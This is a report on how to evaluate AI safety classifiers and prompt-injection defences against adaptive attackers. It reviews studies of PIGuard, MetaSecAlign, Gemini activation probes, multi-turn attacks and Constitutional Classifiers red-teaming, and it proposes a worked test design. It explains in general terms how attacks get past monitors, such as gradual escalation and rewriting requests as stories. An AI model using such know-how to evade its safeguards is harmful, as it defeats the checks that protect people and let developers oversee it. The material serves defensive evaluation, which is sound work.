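| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

Three defences looked strong against the fixed attacks, which succeeded at most 6% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded 50% of the time against PIGuard, and 30% and 25% of the time against the other two. Across the seven defences, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. The increase was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, at 11.5 percentage points.

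Some of the increase comes from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on that many, so they chose 40 in which the unguarded model had already fallen for at least one simple attack. Even with no defence, the highest success rate was 11 points higher on the 40 cases than on the 420. Prompt Sandwiching's rise was only two points, so it isn't evidence that adaptation helped the attacker. PIGuard's 44-point rise is too large to dismiss this way. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have shown how much of the rise came from adaptation.

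The percentages are also imprecise because there are so few cases. Each case changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, and 20 successes out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 65%.

The adaptive attacks on the guarded and unguarded models used the same 40 cases, so comparing their results avoids the problem with the cases. Averaged over the six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, the success rate was 32.1% without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard. Over the five fixed families, it was 33.3% without a defence and 3.3% with PIGuard. PIGuard stopped about nine-tenths of the fixed attacks that would have worked, but had no measurable benefit against the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues found that it helped somewhat, so it may be of use against some adaptive attackers, but neither study shows as much protection as its fixed-attack score suggests.

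The two studies disagree more sharply about MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues' search program beat it in 96% of cases. A similar program in the later study succeeded in only 25% of cases on Qwen3-4B and 20% on Llama-3.1-8B. The models, the cases and the attackers' budgets were all different, so it isn't clear why the results are so far apart. A buyer who read only the later study might think MetaSecAlign reliably stops three-quarters of adaptive attacks.

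He and colleagues also propose a defence called RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action it plans follows from the user's request. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in at most 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). The result is promising, and the same attacks succeeded much more often against other defences. But RETA's developers ran the test themselves, and several defences in the table also had excellent results until someone else attacked them.

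An experiment with earlier versions of RETA shows that a fixed test can reveal little about differences between good defences. He and colleagues trained one version on computer-generated attacks, but without the extra training in reasoning. It let through 4.2% of unfamiliar fixed attacks, and the full version let through 2.9%. The gap was wider under the strongest adaptive attack, which succeeded in 17.5% of cases against the first version and 7.5% against the full one. That difference is only four cases, so a larger test is needed to confirm it.

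### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their study is especially useful because they measured cost and accuracy carefully and were frank about the lack of robustness.

The researchers divided their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing thresholds, and a test set, with no prompts in common. They also made the test examples different in kind from the others. The ordinary requests in the training set came from one Google product, and those in the other two sets came from another. The ordinary requests in the validation set were all non-programming, while those in the test set were all about programming. Only the test set included very long prompts, of which the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens, and two collections of disguised attacks.

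This test design makes the accuracy results more convincing than results from leftover training data would be. It also exposed a serious weakness in older probe designs. A simple linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts because it averaged its score over the whole prompt, and the harmful part hardly affected the average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses the score of the highest-scoring short passage instead, and it missed 3%.

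The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the validation set. The table compares their selected probe with two general-purpose models that they asked for a verdict.

| Test examples | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
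| Ordinary very long requests flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmless short security requests flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten by Gemini missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
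| Overall weighted error | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The overall error gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. Both Gemini models did slightly better than the probe on this measure, but the uncertainty is large enough that Kramár and colleagues call the performance comparable. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run, which helps explain why Google wanted to use probes.

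The cascade that passed the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than either classifier alone. At a cheaper setting, it had a lower error than Flash alone for about one-fiftieth of the cost. These gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers compared the settings on the test data itself. They don't consider this a problem, since they varied only one quantity. The error bars also overlap for most settings.

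The probe did much better on one of the two collections of disguised attacks than on the other. Kramár and colleagues made the first by applying publicly known jailbreaks to their plain attack requests. The probe missed 2.4% of these, far fewer than Flash. They made the second by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request as part of a story. The probe missed 183 of these 431 prompts, about twice as many as Flash. A developer who tested only on known jailbreaks would have concluded that the probe was more robust than Flash.

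Kramár and colleagues call the second collection "adaptive red teaming", but the rewriting model had only one try at each request and got no feedback. The 42.5% is therefore a miss rate on a fixed set, and a persistent attacker could do better. They did tune the rewriting model's instructions in advance, which raised the share of successful jailbreaks from 20% to 26%. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if it got past the classifier and the answer was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training.

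Some probes missed far fewer of the rewritten attacks, but only by flagging more of everything. One missed just 3.9% of them but flagged 44% of the ordinary very long requests. Google could not have used it in a product, so its low miss rate does not show that it was robust in practice.

The researchers had originally planned a more ambitious attacker. It had up to ten tries at each request, and after each try it learned whether it had got past the classifier and whether the answer was harmful. They ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests. The feedback did not help. Ten independent first tries would have succeeded more often than ten successive tries with feedback. When runs shared their successful and failed attempts, the attacker did better than independent first tries would have, but only negligibly.

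This result suggests that adaptation does not always help. An attacking program can receive feedback and use it poorly, so withstanding such a program is weak evidence that a defence is robust. The result also doesn't show that the classifier was robust, because repetition alone can be effective. If every request had a 26% chance of success per try, ten independent tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. If half the requests had a 52% chance and the rest had none, about 50% of requests would succeed within ten tries. Either rate would be far too high for a system that relied on this classifier alone.

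Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and cite Nasr and colleagues' argument that doing so is extremely challenging, if not impossible. They suggest combining probes with measures aimed at users' accounts. Google's decision to put probes into production is still defensible. A detector that takes little compute and catches most undisguised harmful requests reduces misuse by people who don't try very hard, as long as nobody relies on it to stop determined attackers.

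### When longer attacks did worse

In most of these studies, attackers did better once they could respond to the defence. The pattern was less consistent in a 2026 comparison by Cisco. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Cisco tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker continues the conversation after a refusal.

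Cisco tested whole models, so its results don't measure how a separate safety classifier would perform. Cisco also sells security products, including some for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models are vulnerable. Its figures may still be right, but independent confirmation would be welcome.

Many models did worse in longer conversations. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% with multi-turn attacks. Against GPT-5.4, it rose about ninefold, to nearly 25%. Single-prompt attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude models, with rates in the low single digits, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against them 11% to 16% of the time.

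Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off was the most vulnerable model, at 88%. Turning reasoning on cut the rate by more than 40 percentage points. A result for Grok 4.1 Fast would therefore mean little unless readers know whether reasoning was on. Help Net Security reports that Cisco found no public benchmark or model documentation mentioning this difference.

All three of Amazon's Nova models, by contrast, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt attacks. Single-prompt attacks succeeded relatively often against Nova 2 Lite, but its multi-turn attack success rate, about 8%, was the lowest of all 15 models. Ranking the models by single-prompt results therefore gives a different order from ranking them by multi-turn results. For more than half of the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 points.

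An attacker who can send several messages can also stop after one, so having more time to attack doesn't make Nova 2 Lite safer. Its lower multi-turn rate is probably an example of the "hardness inversion" that Gilmer and colleagues treat as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Cisco's conversations were probably less effective against the Nova models than its single prompts, perhaps because a longer exchange gave the models more chances to detect the attacker's intent. A buyer worried about determined attackers should use the higher of the two rates and expect a better attacker to exceed it.

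## Designing an evaluation in which the attacker adapts

When an attack fails, either the classifier withstood it or the attacker wasn't good enough. The choices the tester makes before the first attack mostly determine whether readers can tell which happened. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that AI safety evaluations are experiments and need to be interpreted as carefully as any other. Readers should ask what the researchers measured and which claims that measurement supports.

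### Choices to make before the first attack

The tester starts by writing down the claim. The tester can use the version of the invented announcement that states a threat model to work out whom to recruit, how many messages to allow and what would refute the claim. If the company wrote the claim only after seeing the results, it could dismiss any successful attack as one it had never promised to stop.

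The company then freezes the versions of the classifier and the guarded model, the threshold, the system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the settings that control how the model picks its words. If it updates any of these halfway through a test, nobody can tell whether the attackers ran out of ideas or the update stopped them. Small differences in set-up can also change the results a lot. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one automated attack on the same Llama model in several set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate was between 71% and 85% with a system message and 47% without one.

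The frozen settings should match the ones customers get. Beyer and colleagues point out that most tests make the model choose the most probable token every time, whereas chatbots normally choose with some randomness. A model that always refuses a prompt in the test might therefore sometimes answer it in real use.

Next, the tester decides what the attackers know and what they see after each attempt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, specifies this unusually clearly. The attacking program keeps its earlier messages, the defender's responses and the scorer's feedback, while the defender starts every round with no memory of earlier rounds. This imitates someone who opens a new conversation after each refusal.

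Test attackers should get at least as much information as real ones would have. Giving them more, such as the classifier's score, helps them find weaknesses sooner, but their success then shows only what well-informed attackers can do. A company could start with well-informed attackers and, if they succeed, repeat the test with only the feedback real attackers would get. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from attackers who knew the defence they faced, and identifies the one defence that the researchers couldn't test this way within their budget. Disclosing that gap is more useful to readers than filling it with a flattering result from an attacker who never adapted.

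Budgets need limits on queries, hours and money because attackers differ in which they run out of first. A program can send 1,000 messages quickly, while a person will probably run out of hours first. Beyer and colleagues found that most papers report an attack at a single budget, typically the one that gives the highest success rate the researchers can reach with their resources. They recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate. Recording how many goals the attackers have reached after 10, 100 and 1,000 messages takes almost no extra work and lets readers pick the budget that concerns them.

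The attackers should include both skilled people and search programs. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people found weaknesses that a program missed, but the tester can rerun a program in exactly the same way on a later version of the classifier. The company's own staff can attack too, though they have reasons to want the classifier to pass. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and cannot own shares in the company they evaluate. It also announces that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its risk assessments.

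Finally, the tester sets a stopping rule. Without one, a company may end the test after a week with few successful attacks, and enthusiastic red-teamers may continue until something works. Honest research can have this problem too. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the researchers stopped early because of what they saw in their data, contrary to their plan, and never ran the planned evaluation on held-out examples. They acknowledge that their statistics don't correct for this and treat them as descriptive only. A rule such as "each attacker sends 50 messages per goal, whatever happens" avoids the problem.

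### Controls

The same attackers, or others of equal skill, should also attack the guarded model without its classifier. If they get harmful answers for only two of 40 goals without the classifier, getting none with it is weak evidence that the classifier helps. Programs can be poor attackers. *ADVERSA* (2026) used a language model that its developers had fine-tuned for attacking, but only on single messages. In ten-turn conversations, the model drifted from its task and sometimes refused to attack. The study ran only one conversation for each combination of goal and model, so its success rates are unreliable, but a small sample is enough to show that an attacker can malfunction.

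A deliberately weakened classifier tests the attackers' skill harder than an unprotected model does. The company could retrain the classifier without any examples in one unusual format, creating a gap that the tester knows about and the attackers don't. If the attackers find this gap, their failure to find gaps in the real classifier is better evidence that such gaps are rare or well hidden. An unprotected model can't provide this evidence, because attackers may succeed against it just by asking persuasively.

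Research on image classifiers has had a checklist for such problems since 2019. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask researchers to:

- state a precise threat model
- design adaptive attacks against the specific defence
- report accuracy on unaltered images as well as under attack
- try several different kinds of attack, including some that don't use gradients
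- describe the attacks and their settings in full
- release the code and the trained model so that others can attack it

The checklist also includes sanity tests on the attacks. Attackers should succeed more often when they may change an image more, and nearly always when there is no limit. An attack that refines its changes to an image over many steps should beat one that takes a single step. If the results break these patterns, the attack probably has a fault. Most of the checklist also applies to text, but people who write jailbreaks have no original text to preserve, so there is no size of change to vary. Testers can instead vary the number of messages, and they can replace the no-limit image test with an attack on the unprotected model.

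The tester should also keep some harmful goals hidden. The attackers develop a method on the goals they know about, and the tester then applies it, unchanged, to the hidden ones. A method that works on most of the hidden goals is much more dangerous than a wording that happens to work on one. Hidden goals also stop the company from tuning its classifier to the test.

Testing the classifier alone does not measure the same thing as testing the whole deployed system. Account bans and rate limits may stop an attacker whom the classifier would have let through, and a software fault may show the user an answer that the classifier flagged, as happened in one of Sharma and colleagues' tests. The guarded model's own refusals can also make the classifier look more effective than it is. A developer can avoid this by pairing the classifier with a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse.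 Outsiders rarely have access to such a version, so they depend more on the comparison with the unprotected model.

### Whole conversations and unnecessary refusals

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*. Many of its recommendations for testing models also apply to classifiers. Its starting point is that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The recommendations are mostly about making those tests trustworthy.

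Anthropic objects to single-prompt tests because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually. Business Standard gives the example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

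Testing with a simulated user is an improvement on a fixed list of prompts, and a classifier that reads only the latest message could easily fail such a test. But a simulated user doesn't necessarily try to get past a classifier. To test robustness, it would need a harmful goal, feedback about what was blocked, and enough attempts to use that feedback.

Anthropic's other main objection is to refusal rates. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail people who need support. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For a classifier, the harmless requests should include questions on the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones.

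Anthropic distinguishes observational tests of how a model behaves from causal tests of whether a particular intervention changed that behaviour. Measuring a guarded model's attack success rate is an observational test, and comparing that rate with the unprotected model's is a causal one.

The company wants technical researchers and subject experts to design evaluations together, using new and varied questions that models are unlikely to have seen in training. It also asks testers to report their uncertainty and document their set-up so that others can repeat the test. Some of its advice covers the dangers of running tests. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, according to Ryan. The unprotected control needs similar caution because it tests what a model does with a safeguard switched off.

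### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An attack on a classifier succeeds only if the classifier does not fire and the answer is harmful enough to matter. Testers should record these two judgements separately. A tester who checks only whether the classifier fired will count useless answers as successes, and one who checks only the answers will blame the classifier when it fired but a software fault let the answer through.

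The system's logs settle whether the classifier fired. Judging the answers is much harder, and because human graders are expensive, testers usually give the job to another language model, called an automated judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is an audit of such judges. The researchers attacked four open-weight models using five methods, one of which was simply to ask, with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. An automated judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had rated harmful. They rated 5,205 as harmless and only 1,437, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

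The researchers then tested four other judges on a sample split equally between harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On answers to plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem, since another judge's AUROC on answers from one Llama model was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong, so agreement between them did not guarantee accuracy.

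The paper's title overstates the problem for ordinary use. The audit included only answers that StrongREJECT had rated harmful, so it left out the obvious refusals that make up most of a typical test and are easy to grade. It also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. Those misses would make a defence look stronger than it is, while the false alarms in the audit make it look weaker.

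False alarms are a particular problem in adaptive tests because every attempt gives the judge another chance to make one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 200 messages and gets only harmless answers still has an 87% chance of at least one reported success. In one of the audit's comparisons, an attack that tries large numbers of random variations on a request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

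One correction for judge errors is to multiply the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge reports success on 60% of goals and half of its positive verdicts are right, the corrected rate is 30%. This is only approximate, because a goal with ten flagged answers is more likely to include a real success than a goal with one.

The audit also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged answers are really harmful and the errors are independent, there is about a 92% chance that ten flagged answers include at least one harmful one. But judges often repeat the same mistake, so ten similar answers are weaker evidence than this suggests. Another remedy is to use only requests that judges grade consistently. Keeping the 41 most consistent requests raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline the paper gives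 as 57% in one place and 53% in another. However, the harms that are easiest to grade may not be the ones a company most needs to prevent.

Beyer and colleagues had already found that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. When two popular judges scored more than five million answers, the attack success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks. They advise reporting results from several judges, allowing for false alarms whenever an attacker makes many attempts, and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. The later audit gives less reason to rely on several judges, since averaging their scores did not fix their errors. Disagreement between judges is still an easy way to find answers that need a human grader, but human graders also need to check some of the unanimous verdicts.

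According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that judges may favour longer answers or models from their own developer, and may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful information follows. *CART* (2026), a system for automated red-teaming, keeps the attacker, the target and the judge separate. It recommends human graders, or several judges whose reliability has been checked, for any claim broader than a comparison between systems.

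Human labels can also overstate harm. In the *Coin Flip* audit, people rated whether a model had tried to comply with a request, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. A company that wants to know whether its classifier prevents real harm needs an expert who can tell working instructions from nonsense, and a written standard for how much help is too much.

### A worked example

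Suppose the company behind the invented announcement sets its detector's threshold to flag about 0.1% of harmless traffic, then freezes the detector. When tested on 20,000 new harmless exchanges, the detector flags 24, or 0.12%.

The tester writes 60 harmful goals and hides 20 of them. For each of the 40 open goals, the tester runs 50 recorded attacks, and a search program and a skilled person send 50 messages each. The program and the people see each answer or refusal, but no score. They use all 50 messages even after an apparent success, so a judge's false alarm can't end an attempt early. Different people attack each version of the system, since practice on one version would give them an advantage on the next. Human graders decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count.

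The table gives the number of open goals, out of 40, for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Attacks on each goal | No classifier | Weakened classifier | Frozen classifier | Whole system, with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 recorded attacks | 26 | 14 | 4 | Not tested |
| 50 messages from a program | 36 | 29 | 12 | 3 |
| 50 messages from a skilled person | 38 | 35 | 18 | 8 |

The frozen classifier missed 40 of the 2,000 recorded attacks, so the company could truthfully advertise that it "blocks 98% of known jailbreaks". Twelve of the missed attacks produced harmful answers, which covered four goals, or 10% of the total. The program succeeded on 30% of goals and skilled people on 45%.

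That gap is meaningful because both groups had the same goals, number of attempts and graders. If the company compared the 2% miss rate with the 45%, the gap would be 43 points, but part of it would come from counting prompts in one case and goals in the other. Even the 35 points may not be entirely due to adaptation, because the people may have written better prompts from the start. To find out, the tester could ask another group of equal skill to write 50 messages per goal without seeing any responses.

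The controls make the result easier to trust because they show that the attackers were capable. People succeeded on 38 goals without the classifier and found the gap in the weakened version for 35. The classifier cut their successes from 38 goals to 18, and bans after five flagged messages cut them to eight. In one of those eight cases, the classifier flagged the answer but a software fault displayed it anyway, so the company needs to fix the software as well as the classifier.

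The tester then applies the attackers' most effective method to the 20 hidden goals, and it works on 13. This makes it a universal jailbreak by Cunningham and colleagues' definition. It probably doesn't meet Sharma and colleagues' stricter definition, but that should give the company little reassurance.

With only 40 goals, a true rate of 30% or 60% could have produced a result near 45%. The gap is still large enough that the company should not describe its detector as 98% effective against people who try to beat it.

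### Testing again after a repair

The company would naturally respond by training the detector on the attacks that worked. Those attacks are then recorded attacks, so blocking them shows only that the detector has learned those examples or similar ones.

Suppose the attackers had found 90 successful prompts, and the repaired detector blocks 88 of them (98%) at the same false-positive rate as before. New attackers of similar skill then get 50 messages per goal and succeed on 15 of 40 goals (38%), compared with 18 (45%) before the repair. The detector now blocks nearly all the old prompts, but the drop in the adaptive success rate is small and could easily be due to chance.

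Beyer and colleagues describe a defence called R2D2, whose developers trained a model against an automated attack that pushes the model to begin its answer with a set phrase. The defence worked fairly well against other attacks with the same aim, but the model was still vulnerable to a program that uses a second language model to rewrite the request and relies much less on a set phrase.

Old attacks still belong in the regression checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company often turns a newly discovered failure into a fixed test for later models. The company also uses AI agents to search for further failures, because the two methods provide different information.

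Each new round needs fresh hidden goals if the company has seen the old ones. It should also include some attackers who know about the previous weakness, because real attackers will have heard of it and may try small variations. The company should decide in advance how many rounds to run and report all of them, because reporting only a successful round would be misleading. If an inadequate detector had a 20% chance of passing any one round by luck, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent rounds without being changed at all.

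### From test results to a decision

Even a well-run test leaves open whether the system is safe enough to release. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* places testing inside a five-step process for making that decision:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer says what the safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the people they must stop and any assumptions.
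2. **Establish a safeguards plan.** The plan covers safeguards that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, those that keep dangerous users from accessing it, and those that maintain both over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Third parties should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
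4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Safeguards that were adequate at release may fail when new jailbreaks appear.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shares it with relevant third parties for criticism and, where possible, publishes a redacted version.

The institute accepts fixed test sets as one kind of evidence, so a developer could complete much of step three using results on recorded attacks. Those results may be enough for some requirements in step one, but not for a requirement that the safeguards stop determined people.

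Reassessment is perhaps the easiest step to neglect, because it comes after release. In the worked example, a new version of the guarded model would be a good reason to repeat the adaptive test, even if the classifier had not changed.

### Expense and what a small team can do

In the worked example, skilled people attempt 40 attack goals against each of four versions of the system, which takes 160 sessions. At an hour per session and an invented rate of $100 an hour, the sessions cost $16,000. Grading 1,500 answers at three minutes each would take another 75 hours, and subject experts may charge far more than the attackers.

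Search programs can also require a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one widely used attack, at its default settings, runs the target model 256,000 times per harmful request, counting one run for each token or candidate prompt the model processes. A program that has another language model rewrite the request needs about 60,000 runs across the two models, plus the compute for the judge. Testers can often use less compute, since the first attack reached substantial success rates in far fewer steps than its default.

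A small team should start with recorded attacks that are already public, and pay people to invent new ones only if the classifier does well on those. Harmless prompts also take little work to test, because each needs only one answer. If the classifier passes this stage, the team can skip testing the weakened classifier and the full system, and have skilled people attempt ten attack goals with and without the classifier. This takes 20 hours, which costs $2,000 at the same rate, and the team can probably grade every apparent success by hand.

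Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests can reveal large effects, and cite a study that convincingly demonstrated adaptive attacks with about 50 examples. They would rather researchers used a standard subset of a public dataset than picked their own, because otherwise anyone comparing results has to rerun everything. A team that tests a commercial product should get the provider's permission first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

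A test this small is much better at exposing a weak classifier than at confirming a strong one. If people succeed on nine of ten goals without the classifier and six with it, the team knows not to rely on the classifier alone. If they succeed on none with it, the team can report that skilled people failed on ten goals in ten hours, but that is far from showing that the classifier protects against jailbreaks.

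## Putting a number on robustness

In the worked example, skilled people got harmful answers for 18 of 40 goals despite the frozen classifier. They spent an hour and 50 messages on each goal and charged $100 an hour. The company could publish this result in four different units.

| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate at a stated budget | 45% of goals within 50 messages |
| Median time to first success | More than an hour |
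| Successes per thousand attempts | 9 goals reached per thousand messages |
| Money spent per success | $222 per goal reached |

Most readers would find "9 in 1,000" more reassuring than "45%", although both describe the same 40 hours of attacks.

### What each unit hides

An attack success rate does not show how much of the budget the attackers needed. *Risk Under Pressure* gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it on the first attempt, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%.

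A reader also can't work out the attack success rate at one budget from the rate at another. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the AI safety company Gray Swan found that prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, the rate would reach about 21% within 150 attacks. If 2.3% of the test cases were easy and the rest were impossible, it would stay at 2.3%. Models with similar results under one kind of attack can also differ under another, as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did in Cisco's *proprietary problems* once attackers could continue the conversation.

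Time to first success depends on what the attackers already knew. Someone who spends an afternoon adapting a method that took months to develop may report only the afternoon. Testers often have to rely on self-reported times, because usage logs don't record the time people spend thinking.

The number of successes per thousand attempts depends on how many weak attempts people make. If a program sends 10,000 slight variations of a prompt that never works, the rate falls even though the classifier is no harder to beat.

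Cost per successful attack puts human and automated attacks on the same scale, since wages and computing both have a price. But the figure changes whenever a provider changes its prices, and it usually leaves out the cost of building the attackers' tools.

All four units count every success equally, regardless of its value to the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a rating for cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes this value into account. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere scores zero for added capability, however hard it was to find. The forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects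 comments. The scores are only ranks, so a jailbreak that scores two for ease of discovery isn't necessarily twice as easy to find as one that scores one.

### When no attack succeeds

In the worked example, 22 of the 40 sessions ended without a harmful answer. Statisticians call these results censored, because the tester knows only that a success would have taken more than an hour, if it came at all. Averaging only the successful sessions would understate the classifier's robustness, and recording the others as "never" would overstate it.

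If every session fails, the test gives only a lower bound on the attacker's cost, and this bound is lower than the amount the tester spent. The reason is the rule of three, the same rule of thumb that limits what a company can claim about false alarms. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

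(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Likewise, a company that spends $4,000 on attacks without a success can claim only that a success costs at least about $1,300 on average.

The limit is valid only for independent attempts of the kind the tester sampled. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates and the classifier reacts mainly to the template, the test is closer to 20 attempts than to 1,000, and the upper limit is about 14%. The test gives no limit for other kinds of attack, such as attempts in Turkish when all the sampled attempts were in English.

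### The 2025 prototype

Nobody found a universal jailbreak when Anthropic red-teamed its first Constitutional Classifiers, so the result is censored. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The researchers told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, participants could also resubmit a report once, after learning which of their answers had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

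Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports. Their best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the abstract's figure of over 3,000 hours is conservative. However, they warn that participants may have overstated their hours. If the rule of three applied to hours of work, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would be compatible with a rate of one every 1,600 hours, or less than nine hours of work by each active participant.

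Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When the researchers required similar detail instead of half, no report contained answers to more than five questions. The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. Only four reports met the half-detail standard on the hardest question, while more than 30 met it on the easiest, so a participant could have achieved a universal jailbreak under the same rules if all ten questions had been like the easiest.

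Even the partial successes may overstate the harm. The most successful participants mainly reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or got very long answers that scored points because they contained so much. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the attackers had found the grading easier to exploit than the classifiers.

The more serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Its robustness at that refusal rate is weak evidence of how robust a usable version would be, because that version would have to accept many more requests, which may include some attacks.

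Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers. One version covered the same range of weapons as the prototype and refused about 1.7% of traffic. Another, which covered only chemical weapons, added 23.7% to computation and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

To compare the prototype with the improved version that covered the same weapons, the researchers replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against a model without classifiers, 0.5% of the time against the prototype, and even less often against the improved version. But Sharma and colleagues caution that the result may not be fully representative, because red-teamers never targeted the improved version. It was tested on recorded attacks that red-teamers had made against the prototype.

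### Four systems and 21 bypasses

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four systems that had all faced human attackers. They counted an attack as a serious bypass if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The paper doesn't give confidence intervals for its rates, so the intervals below are calculated from its counts.

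| System | Guarded model | Relative compute | Serious bypasses | Queries | Bypasses per thousand queries (95% interval) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
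| Final system, with a probe as first stage | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

The intervals assume that bypasses occur independently and at a constant rate, which means that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If a test of a given size produces λ bypasses on average, the probability of getting exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The interval includes every λ for which the observed count would be neither surprisingly low nor surprisingly high. For a count of one, the interval runs from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing these limits by 198,000 queries gives the final system's interval of 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries.

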